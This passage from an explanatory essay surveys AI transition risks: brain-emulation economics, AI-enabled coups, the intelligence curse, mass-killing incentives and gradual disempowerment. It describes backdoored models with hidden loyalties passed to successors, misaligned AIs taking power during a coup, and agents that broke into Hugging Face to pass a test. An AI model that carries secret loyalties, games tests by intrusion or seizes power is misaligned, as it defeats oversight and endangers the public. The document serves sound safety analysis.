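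Nobody has emulated even a worm to that standard. Biologists have known the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for nearly forty years, but a leading simulation covers only 136 of them, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). Researchers have complete connectomes for the fruit fly, but the largest piece of human brain they have mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

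In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company published code for the brain, which builds on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, but not for the connection to the body, which was the new part. In September, people online used a newer fly connectome to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome shows how many connections two neurons share but not how strong or fast they are, so programmers must guess these values or adjust them until the model behaves properly. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one chip, so computing power is not the obstacle at this scale.

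Learning is harder to reproduce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with an AI's help, points out that most existing models leave out the changes by which brains learn. An em without them might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not form memories or learn a new job. If programmers got these changes slightly wrong, the em might resemble the original person after years of taking a drug.

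Most experts think human emulation is a long way off. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it "a few decades away". The memo estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year to achieve it, and could easily need longer, because the work would still involve growing neurons, testing the methods on mice and scanning a human brain. If AIs overtake human researchers around 2027, as some forecasters expect, ems will arrive in a world that AIs already dominate. Hanson's scenario, in which ems transform the economy first, therefore probably requires AI progress to stall or governments to halt it.

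The first ems would also be expensive. By the memo's rough estimate, one em would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour, and could run at up to about five times human speed. The work a human does in an hour would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000 from an em, compared with $200 from a skilled human. If the cost halved every year, ems would take five to eight years to become as cheap as people, and by then AIs would probably be much cheaper.

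### Wages, speed and monthly doubling

Suppose these costs do fall, and an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies. As more ems compete for work, wages fall, and copying stops being profitable only when an em earns roughly what it costs to run. An em can live on that wage because it needs only computers, power and a network connection, but a human doing the same work couldn't buy enough food with it.

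According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects nearly all ems to descend from a few hundred to a thousand people, most of them among the most productive alive. Each person's clan of copies might number billions or even trillions. Hanson thinks ems could run up to a thousand times faster than humans, far beyond the memo's limit for present hardware.

He bases his growth forecast partly on history. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* lists the three transitions he considers most disruptive so far: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his estimates, the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming economy about every thousand years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut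 the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson does not have. Two earlier jumps are indeed weak evidence. An economy that doubled every month would also have to double its factories and power stations every month, and fast thinking alone would not build them. But the danger to humans doesn't depend on the exact rate, because wages would fall in much the same way if the economy doubled every year.

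The table shows what monthly doubling would mean for somebody who starts with $10,000, reinvests everything and keeps pace with the economy.

| Time passed | Size of the economy | Value of the investment | Time experienced by an em at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times today's | $20,000 | 83 years |
| 6 months | 64 times | $640,000 | 500 years |
| 1 year | 4,096 times | $41 million | 1,000 years |
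| 2 years | 16.8 million times | $168 billion | 2,000 years |

Somebody who starts with nothing still has nothing after two years, and can no longer earn enough for food and rent. Helping such people would take very little of the economy's output, since after one year a tax of 0.1% would raise about four times what the whole world produces today. But somebody with power would have to want to impose the tax, and people without assets or useful work would have little influence over that decision. Hanson says fairly little about these people. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that Hanson assumes ems are as human as anyone else, and that a truly neutral author would have spent about half of the book on biological humans.

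### Whether ems would respect human property

Humans who own assets are safe only if ems respect their property. Hanson expects ems to do so, partly because the two groups would share a legal system. The first ems would remember living under human law, and they would use the same courts and own shares in the same companies as humans. Ems would also need secure property rights to save and lend money and to rent the computers they run on, so an em that helped to cancel human property rights would weaken the rules that protect its own. Hanson compares humans to today's retired people, whom younger workers could rob but generally don't.

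Ems would also gain little from theft. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth. An economy that doubles every 30 days grows by 1% in about ten hours, so ems could gain as much by waiting that long, although the wait would feel like more than a year to the fastest of them. Unlike the people in Thompson's model, whom a ruler spares because they produce something, Hanson's retired humans can be safe without producing anything, as long as robbing them would unsettle everybody else.

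The weak point is that ems might rob humans without unsettling anybody else. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson compares the humans of the em era to foragers and subsistence farmers in the industrial world. This is much more worrying than a comparison to retired people, because industrial societies took most of the foragers' land. Foragers rarely held property under the law of the people who took it, as Hanson could reply, but the Cherokee had treaties with the United States and won a case in its Supreme Court in 1832, and the army still drove them from their land in 1838. White Americans did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. Ems could similarly agree to rob only biological humans, who would be easy to identify.

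Humans would be an easy target. They would be rich and extremely slow, and eight billion of them would make up less than 1% of a population that included a trillion ems. In a single day, an em parliament running at a thousand times human speed could debate a new tax on humans for nearly three years of its own time, and it could take what humans had without breaking any law.

Even without theft or special taxes, human influence would shrink. Suppose the economy doubles 12 times a year but human wealth doubles only 11 times, because people spend part of their income. After a year humans are 2,048 times richer, but their share of the economy has halved. After ten years it is about a thousandth of its original size. Humans could still buy almost anything that factories make, but ems could outbid them for land, whose supply would not grow.

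Hanson suggests that the em era could be over within a year or two of human time. A review of his book, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), points out that he doesn't discuss what stranger minds might dominate afterwards. Humans who planned to live on their investments would need those later minds to honour the same property rights.

### Stolen computers and the case for starting early

Ems depend on computing time more than on any other property. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be fairly safe if people could enforce their rights to computing time, but likely to upset the balance of power between states if computing time were easy to steal. An attacker who seized enough computers could delete the ems on them, run copies of his own soldiers or workers instead, and use the stolen machines to attack others. Eckersley and Sandberg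 tentatively think that defenders can keep computers secure, though the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt this.

They also think it would be safer for ems to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make their effect more gradual. By the memo's figures, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 ems. If the stock of chips then doubled every year, it could run about five million by the end of 2037. People would have years to adjust their laws while numbers were small if ems first arrived in 2027, but might face millions almost at once if ems first arrived in 2037.

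But hurrying could bring dangerous AI closer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that researchers would learn to emulate parts of a brain before they could emulate a whole one. AI developers might then use those parts to build a powerful mind that was not a copy of any person. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene think this is far from certain, because researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

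### Groups of copies that act as one

Hanson's ems mostly behave like people with jobs, savings and a wish to stay alive. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour ems that don't mind dying. An employer could save an em at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make the em several times as productive. The employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Most people would resist such treatment, but someone who regarded all her copies as herself, or who cared more about a cause than her own survival, might accept it.

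Such people may not be very rare. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. When wages only just cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers. They would then make up most of the population unless some authority prevented it.

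In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers each have weapons that would destroy the other, but whoever strikes first would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the loss like any other deletion and make new copies once it had new hardware. At one doubling a month, it would return to its former size in a little over three months, since 10% must double about 3.3 times to reach 100%. Humans who lived near either side could not be restored, so a superorganism could exterminate humans in a war that had nothing to do with them.

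It could also staff an army or a police force with copies of one saved em, replacing each copy before its views had time to change. Shulman thinks there could be one such copy for every other resident. Rulers who ordered massacres have had to worry that some of their soldiers would refuse. In an army of identical copies, either nearly all would refuse or nearly all would obey, so human lives could depend on the character of the one person copied and on whoever chose that person.

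The same ability could make peace easier. Rival superorganisms could have joint teams of inspectors watch every citizen of both powers, and could regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier state so that neither side had to fear spying. Shulman thinks such teams could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or protect a liberal constitution, but could also make a tyranny permanent. He concludes that superorganisms make unrestrained competition less likely and global rule by ems with objectionable values more likely.

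### Whether human origin makes a mind safer

The best reason to trust an em is that a faithful emulation of a kind person would, by definition, be kind for the same reasons she was. A model that merely imitated her might stop being kind in situations unlike those it had learned from, but the em's kindness should carry over better. The em would also know what people want and have living relatives among them. Soares and Yudkowsky fear that an AI's concern for humans would miss the "narrow target" of the people now alive, but an em would start out with the right kind of concern.

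If sparing humanity takes a billionth of a powerful civilisation's resources, as Greenblatt estimates, even a rather selfish copied human would probably agree to it. This is an advantage over an AI whose aims nobody knows.

But an em could also inherit the hatred and cruelty behind the massacres that Annas and colleagues describe. No human has ever had to cope with waking up as software, meeting a thousand copies of herself and thinking far faster than her family. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy under those conditions, and warns that an imperfect one might be "effectively drunk or insane".

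Editing an em could remove what made the original person trustworthy. Shulman expects owners to alter ems by mimicking the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes, and to keep whatever raises output. The memo argues that making a person much more intelligent would disturb her mind far more than any drug does, and that researchers would probably find the effects harder to interpret than changes to an AI they had designed. It adds that researchers can already see far more of what happens inside language models than inside brains. They could also read every signal in an em's software, as Shulman notes, but they might not know what the signals meant.

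Selection could have the same effect even if nobody edited anything. An em that is merely fond of humans is at no disadvantage, but one that gives 1% of its wages to support them, or turns down work that would harm them, has less money left for hardware than an otherwise identical rival. When wages barely cover hardware, it may be unable to pay for the computer it runs on. The ems that multiplied would tend to be those whose sympathy had the least influence on what they did. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would also experience a thousand years in one calendar year, after which the human families of the first ems would be about as remote to their copies as the Norman Conquest is to people today.

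Ems with wealth or political power would be under less pressure and could choose to protect humans. Shulman therefore recommends choosing the first people to copy for their benevolence as well as their productivity, and testing them carefully. He doesn't expect this to hold indefinitely without some authority that can restrain competition. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likewise argues that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. On that view, humans should rely on ems' sympathy only for a short time, while most ems are still recent, unedited copies of people who agreed to help.

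## Obedient AIs controlled by a few people

An army of obedient AIs would never refuse a criminal order, so everyone's safety would depend on who commanded it. An army of copies of one em might refuse if the person copied was decent enough. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They say much less about what the new rulers would do with everybody else, which matters just as much to whether people survive.

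### The people a ruler needs

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even a dictator can't rule alone. He needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920, for example, troops occupied Berlin and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days.

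Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers opened fire on the crowds. A refusal protects people only if enough others refuse too, or if the ruler can't find replacements. AIs that could do the work of soldiers and clerks would let a ruler replace all of them.

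Obedient AIs would also make a plot easier to hide, because the plotter would need fewer people. Suppose each person he recruits has a 5% chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody reports him is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if he needs 100 recruits, and about 86% if he needs three. Real recruits influence one another, and many will join only if they expect the plot to succeed, but a plotter who needs fewer of them still has a better chance of keeping his secret.

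### Loyal AIs, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make such a coup more likely. In one, a leader replaces people with AIs that openly answer to him. A president might persuade the armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons quickly to keep up with a rival country, and then insist that the weapons put his orders first. Even if the law still forbade him to use them against his own citizens, he could do so without any officer's agreement. In civilian offices, loyal AIs could help him watch and prosecute his opponents well before any military action. After a coup, strikes would achieve little, and he could replace even the supporters who had helped him.

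AIs might also have loyalties that almost nobody knows about. The head of an AI company could order its AIs to build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which would do the same for theirs. An army that bought one of the later models would think the model obeyed the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the most dangerous source of hidden loyalties, especially once AIs have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Researchers have already trained language models to behave well until a particular signal appears. These experiments show only that the simplest version of a hidden loyalty is possible, because one that shaped an AI's plans for years would be far more complicated.

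The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable AIs for themselves. An official who ran a national AI project could restrict its newest system to his own staff, supposedly for security, and use its advice to outmanoeuvre the courts and the legislature. If AIs were also doing the project's research, its lead could grow until no outsider had a system good enough to detect what he was doing. He also would not have to defeat the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the other forces stayed out of the fight.

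These developments reinforce one another, because someone with exclusive access to the best AIs could use them to hide loyalties from auditors. The oversight committee in *AI 2027* has both exclusive access and openly loyal AIs.

### Safeguards that make AIs less obedient

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Independent teams should check for hidden loyalties by auditing the systems, their training data and their training code. A company's security should hold even against its own executives, and several independent bodies should have access to its strongest systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging the leading AI projects into one, unless merging them is needed to reduce another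 risk.

An AI that followed these rules would no longer be fully obedient, because it would refuse some of its controller's orders, as human soldiers can. It would have to judge which orders were unlawful, which is difficult if a leader has declared an emergency or just had the law rewritten. If it refused too readily, it could paralyse a legitimate government during a real crisis. People might also struggle to tell a principled refusal from the first sign of misalignment.

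A leader who is already powerful could remove many of the safeguards on his way to seizing power. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but point out that he couldn't easily remove those that other organisations control, such as a supplier's technical limits on how its AIs can be used. They also think leaders have a reason to agree on safeguards early, while none of them knows who would win. That is probably true of leaders who think they might lose, but less so of one who is confident of winning.

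One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a plotter must trust his AIs to seize power for him, and can't easily use other people to check on them during the coup. If the AIs are secretly misaligned, he has given them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves, so an attempt at human dictatorship could end in an AI takeover. The reader added that if the AIs do hand him power, this is at least some evidence that the work on making AIs obedient has succeeded.

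Each danger also makes the other more likely. If the winner of the race to superintelligence could rule everyone else, rivals have more reason to hurry and less reason to test their systems. A misaligned AI could also gain influence by offering ambitious people help against one another. Preventing coups would often make an AI takeover less likely, but the two aims can conflict. For example, a single government project might find it easier to slow down and test its AIs, but it would also put all the strongest systems under one command.

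### The intelligence curse

Whoever wins, the new rulers would govern eight billion people whose work they did not need. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money, mostly through taxes or profits, and can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools and roads because they help people earn more. If AIs did all the work, that gain would disappear.

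Drago and Laine compare the result to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil money needs enough roads to get the oil to the port and has little financial reason to build more. AI would probably be worse in this respect. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people as engineers, officials and soldiers.

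Drago and Laine argue that customers' preference for humans does not guarantee that some jobs will always belong to them. Most parents may still want a human teacher, but they can't pay her if they have no income, and the government has little reason to pay her if it gains nothing from educated children. Governments could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income, but they fear that a country that did so would fall behind competitors that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

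Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had slightly over $8,000 a year per person in resource income, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Roughly one in ten children born there died because of government neglect and would have survived at Oman's rate.

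Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money spend it on the public when they fear revolt. Most of the Gulf monarchies built welfare states for this reason, and Oman is the clearest case. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against rulers with advanced AI, who could spot nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones. Norwegians are rich for a different reason. Their country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. If the comparison holds, the institutions a country has before AI replaces its workers, which a coup would destroy, will matter more than the ones it tries to build afterwards.

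Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* don't believe the usual account of the resource curse, and countries with bad governments might indeed depend on oil because nothing else can flourish there. Another reader argued that AIs able to run a whole economy would already be too dangerous for anyone to control, so they would get rid of people before unemployment became the main problem. He complained that the essays seemed to leave out extinction. His criticism is fair to the essays as a forecast, but it doesn't apply if AIs stay obedient, which is the only case where the essays' argument needs to hold.

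The comparison with oil states is much stronger evidence for neglect than for extermination. Equatorial Guinea's government let children die of preventable diseases, but it did not try to exterminate the population. The country's worst massacres took place under the previous dictator, before it had any oil income.

### When governments kill

Governments have nevertheless killed millions of their own people. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a group in power that can kill members of another group. In the model, mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is high, society is polarised, workers produce little, and institutions oblige the group in power to share the resource income. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups support the main predictions, including the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

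It may seem odd that an obligation to share makes killing more likely. A simplified example, which is this reference's own, shows why. A country has two groups of 50 people each, and the group in power collects 100 from oil. Each member of the other group also pays it *t* in taxes. If the oil money must be divided equally per head, the group in power gets 50 from oil and 50*t* in taxes. If it kills 25 members of the other group, its share of the oil money rises to 100 × 50/75, or about 66.7, and its taxes fall to 25*t*. Leaving aside the losses from fighting, killing is profitable when

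66.7 + 25*t* > 50 + 50*t*, or *t* < 0.67

If the group in power can keep all the oil money, it has 100 whether or not it kills anyone, and killing people only reduces the taxes it collects.

If AIs did all the work, *t* would fall to zero. Rulers would then always profit from killing if they still had to share, and would neither gain nor lose if they could keep everything. A basic income that divided the proceeds of AI equally among all citizens would therefore give rulers a motive to have fewer citizens. Courts that can make a ruler share his income can usually also stop him from murdering people, so this is no argument against a basic income in a working democracy. The dangerous time would be just after a coup, when people still had a claim on the money but had lost the institutions that protected them. *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* similarly warns about outside intervention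 that nobody can tell whether setting minimum standards for the treatment of a defeated minority will help without knowing the country's economic structure and social divisions.

Killing people would also save very little in an economy as rich as the one Hanson expects, where supporting everyone would take a tiny share of output. Few people would commit mass murder for so little, though some rulers have killed for reasons unrelated to money.

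Fear has probably been the more common reason for mass killing. *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* describes such killings as planned, carried out by groups in power, and typical of the end of a civil war. In the early 1980s Guatemala's army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages because it suspected the villagers of supporting guerrillas. Rulers with obedient AIs would have less to fear from villagers once they had firm control. They would be most tempted to kill while still seizing power, when they might face resistance in every city.

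Rulers who are secure in power do not always stop killing either. Stalin had no organised rivals left in 1937, yet his police shot almost 700,000 people in that year and the next. Nor do rulers always spare people whose labour they need. The Khmer Rouge needed workers to grow rice for export, yet it killed, starved or worked to death at least 1.5 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people.

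All the regimes in this record needed workers, even if only to pump oil, and thousands of other people to find and shoot their victims. Nobody has data on rulers who needed neither. Such rulers would probably have much the same motives as those in the record, but they could act on them more easily. When a dictator has ordered mass murder in a moment of rage, the people he depended on to carry it out have often delayed, deliberately misunderstood the order or warned the victims, whereas obedient AIs would carry it out at once.

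### What rulers would want from other people

A human ruler has reasons to keep people alive that an indifferent AI lacks. He may have children, friends and a home town. He may want people to admire him, and praise from machines that have no choice may not satisfy him. He may enjoy company, love his country or think that murder is wrong. But most of these reasons protect only some people. His family and friends are a tiny share of humanity, and a million admirers would be more than enough. A patriot might look after his own country and care nothing for the rest of the world.

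As with ems, even a weak concern for strangers could lead the people in control to spare everyone else, because doing so would take so little. But people who lead coups are not a random sample of humanity, and they may be less likely than most to have that concern.

In a rough note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks it plausible that a human ruler would be worse than an AI. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that present AIs are more patient, honest and unselfish than most of us. He also argues that people learn that bad behaviour sometimes brings rewards, whereas an AI's makers can choose what to reward. He concedes that future AIs will spend more of their training on getting tasks done and less on being helpful and harmless, which could make them less nice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test give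 that worry some support. One reader replied that he and others had considered the question before and concluded that human rule would probably be better on average.

The answer depends a good deal on which people and which AIs would seize power. A commenter on the note points out that we know much less about what AIs will value than about what people value, and that a takeover is itself evidence of bad values. This can reverse Davidson's conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose kindness scores follow a bell curve in both groups. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, so they are kinder, but their standard deviation is 3 because we are much less certain about them. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the people who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. With a small enough standard deviation for AIs, the people who seize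 power would be less kind than the AIs that do.

An average also hides the risk of deliberate cruelty. An AI with no interest in people has no reason to make them suffer, but a person who has seized the world may well be unusually vain, vengeful or cruel, because such people are more likely to try. He might keep his enemies alive to punish them. With medicine far more advanced than today's, and AI guards that would never take pity on prisoners or accept a bribe, he could do this for a very long time. For those prisoners, survival could be worse than the quick death in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

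### How this case differs from an indifferent AI

| Question | People who command obedient AIs | An indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to kill | Fear, revenge or ideology, and a small saving | People are in the way, use resources or might build a rival |
| Means | Often a legal command over armies and factories already | It has to win control of them first |
| Need for living humans | Not for work, but perhaps for company and admiration | None once machines can do all the work |
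| Speed | The coup could take days, and replacing workers would take years | Depends on how soon it can do without human workers |
| Chance to change the result | Before the armed forces rely on AIs, and later if the rulers fall out or die | Mostly before the takeover |

A ruler who spared only 1,000 relatives, friends and followers would kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, but by Rodriguez's estimate the survivors could continue the species. Extinction is therefore much less likely under a human ruler than under an indifferent AI. The chance of mass death is harder to compare, because it depends on whether the ruler's weak concern for strangers outweighs his fears and hatreds, and on whether he faces resistance.

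A coup needs AIs that can replace soldiers, or at least outwit their commanders, so it may be possible long before robots can replace miners and electricians. Until then, workers could still strike, as they did against Kapp, which is partly reassuring. This period could last for decades by Lee's estimate of when AIs will be able to do without people, but by Cotra's it could be over in a few years. A ruler who expected it to be short could simply pay workers well until it ended.

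After the gap closes, people's main hope would be a change among the rulers themselves. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They could do this because the guards now obeyed them. AIs loyal to one man might keep enforcing his last orders after his death, unless he had told them to accept a successor. Better medicine or uploading might also let him live much longer than Stalin did.

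## Obedient AIs with many owners: gradual disempowerment

If millions of people and companies each had their own obedient AI, one ruler would find it much harder to use AIs against everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could still lose control of the future, even if no AI rebelled and nobody tried to seize power. They also presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experiments.

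Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need human work, and they make the same argument about culture. The dependence on human work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, but it would disappear if AIs did the work. People also have some direct influence through voting and choosing what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose much of its force as well. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each owner hands a little more work to AIs that are faster or cheaper, and owners who refuse lose business to those who don't.

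People can hand over work without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back the authority. They count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

### The economy

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced could usually move to others. AIs that could do any mental job, and eventually any physical one, would leave no other work for people to move to. An owner who wanted to keep human staff would struggle to. A commenter on the paper imagines two competing companies, one far more automated than the other. Investors prefer the more automated company, which cuts its prices, takes the other's customers and spends the profits on more automation until the other goes bankrupt. This could happen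 even if both companies' AIs did exactly what their owners wanted.

Wages also affect what the economy produces. Companies build homes and grow food because people can pay for them, and most people pay out of their wages. If wages disappeared, companies would produce more for whoever still had money.

But those buyers might still be human. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner wouldn't need to supervise his AIs, since he could tell them to make him as much money as possible. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

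This is a serious gap in the economic argument. Competition may well put nearly everyone out of work, and people who own nothing would then have no income of their own. But humanity as a whole would become poor only if AIs owned property themselves or managed their owners' property in ways that did not serve the owners. Competition alone does not obviously lead to either.

### Culture

Ideas that leave their followers unable to feed themselves or raise children usually don't last. The Shakers, an American religious community that required celibacy, shrank from several thousand members in the mid-19th century to a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check on harmful ideas depends on movements needing people. If AIs wrote a movement's sermons, ran its farms and found its converts, the movement could prosper while its members did badly. AIs could also produce most of what people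 read and watch, and provide much of their company.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the historical point, but replies that people would still be the audience. If they have the money, they decide which films and ideologies are profitable. People whom AIs exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The critique concedes that apps such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses, and it doesn't claim to rule out a cultural disaster.

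The reply is reasonable as long as people remain rich, so the argument about culture depends largely on the one about the economy. The reply also requires that people can recognise a harmful influence before it has spread to nearly everyone. People took decades to recognise the harm from cigarettes, and AIs could produce new temptations much faster.

### The state

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He was explaining why Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries.

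An example with invented numbers shows how the need could disappear. A state has a budget of 100, of which 60 comes from taxes on work. It spends 30 on the schools, clinics and buses that people need in order to work. AI firms then raise the budget to 300, while taxes on work fall to 5.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 300 |
| Taxes on work | 60 | 5 |
| Loss if neglect halves the taxes on work | 30, or 30% of the budget | 2.5, or 0.8% of the budget |
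| Effect of abolishing the services and losing all taxes on work | Loses 60 and saves 30, so it is 30 worse off | Loses 5 and saves 30, so it is 25 better off |

The state could now afford the services more easily, since they take up only 10% of its budget instead of 30%. But it no longer gains anything by providing them. It would continue only if voters could still insist on it or officials cared about people.

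Voters may be able to insist for a long time. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would matter less once AIs advised politicians, drafted the laws and interpreted them, since few people could follow what the state was doing. AIs could also replace police and soldiers, who might have refused orders. Duvenaud adds that people living on a basic income could get richer only by persuading the government to give them more, so many might feel forced to become full-time activists.

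*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose influence in this way, but sees no reason why the people who formally run the state would. They would have legal authority, wealth and truthful AIs to tell them what was in their interest. On this view, competition would probably make everyone else powerless, leaving a small elite in control without needing a coup.

### How a loss in one area causes losses in the others

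Kulveit and colleagues think people would find it hard to use one kind of influence to protect another. Suppose a country bans driverless lorries to protect drivers' jobs. Companies that use driverless lorries abroad grow faster and spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising against the ban. AIs that write the news blame the ban for high food prices. The government lifts the ban, the drivers lose their jobs and stop paying income tax, and the next government has less reason to listen to them. The companies also have more money for the next campaign.

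A simple formula, which is this reference's own, shows why the strength of these links matters. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence over the economy, and every loss causes a further loss elsewhere that is *k* times as large. The total loss is

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10/(1 − *k*)

if *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, people lose 20 units in all, and if it is 0.9, they lose 100. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Nobody has measured anything like *k*, and it might be well below 1.

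Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and in the formula their resistance would lower *k*. He compares their reaction to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

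His criticism makes it less plausible that people would gradually lose power without protest, since millions of unemployed people are unlikely to stay quiet. But he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and he says his historical comparisons mainly illustrate recurring patterns. Resistance could itself be dangerous, as in de Garis's forecast of a war over whether to build superior machines.

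### From lost influence to lost lives

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people have more than before but a shrinking share of the total. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy around them is enormously rich.

Whether people starve depends on prices as well as on their share of the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while people's total income grows only from 100 to 200, so their share falls to 2%. If food for everyone still costs 10, as it did at the start, they are better off than before. But AI firms may want the same land and energy for computers and factories. If their demand raises the price of the food to 250, people can't buy enough of it even with their entire income.

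The table sets out the steps from lost jobs to starvation and how well *Gradual Disempowerment* supports each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AIs replace human workers, and wages disappear | Argued: competition favours whoever uses the cheaper worker |
| People also lose the income from what they own | Mostly asserted: competition does not require AIs to own anything |
| States stop supporting people who can't pay | Argued as an incentive, which officials and voters could still resist |
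| AI firms outbid people for land and energy | Argued in principle, with no estimate of how far prices would rise |
| Nobody restores the supply of food in time | Partly argued: the feedbacks weaken resistance, but it is unclear why resistance would fail once people were starving |

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked for a concrete story in which each step was plausible and the remaining humans slowly starved while AIs colonised the stars. He could not construct one himself. He thought that if voters were going hungry, a politician who promised to stop building golden statues for AIs should win easily, and he asked what would prevent that.

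Another participant doubted that keeping people alive would be cheap, because the land and energy that sustain a person could instead support AIs that do far more valuable work. The answer was that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of the world's present output, and would cost a smaller share if AI made the economy grow. The reply was that food alone is a low standard, and that letting everyone live as comfortably as today would take roughly 100% of present output. The 1% figure also assumes prices close to today's, and competition for land could raise them a great deal. But even at much higher prices, a small share of a vast economy could feed everyone, as in Hanson's em economy, if somebody powerful wanted that.

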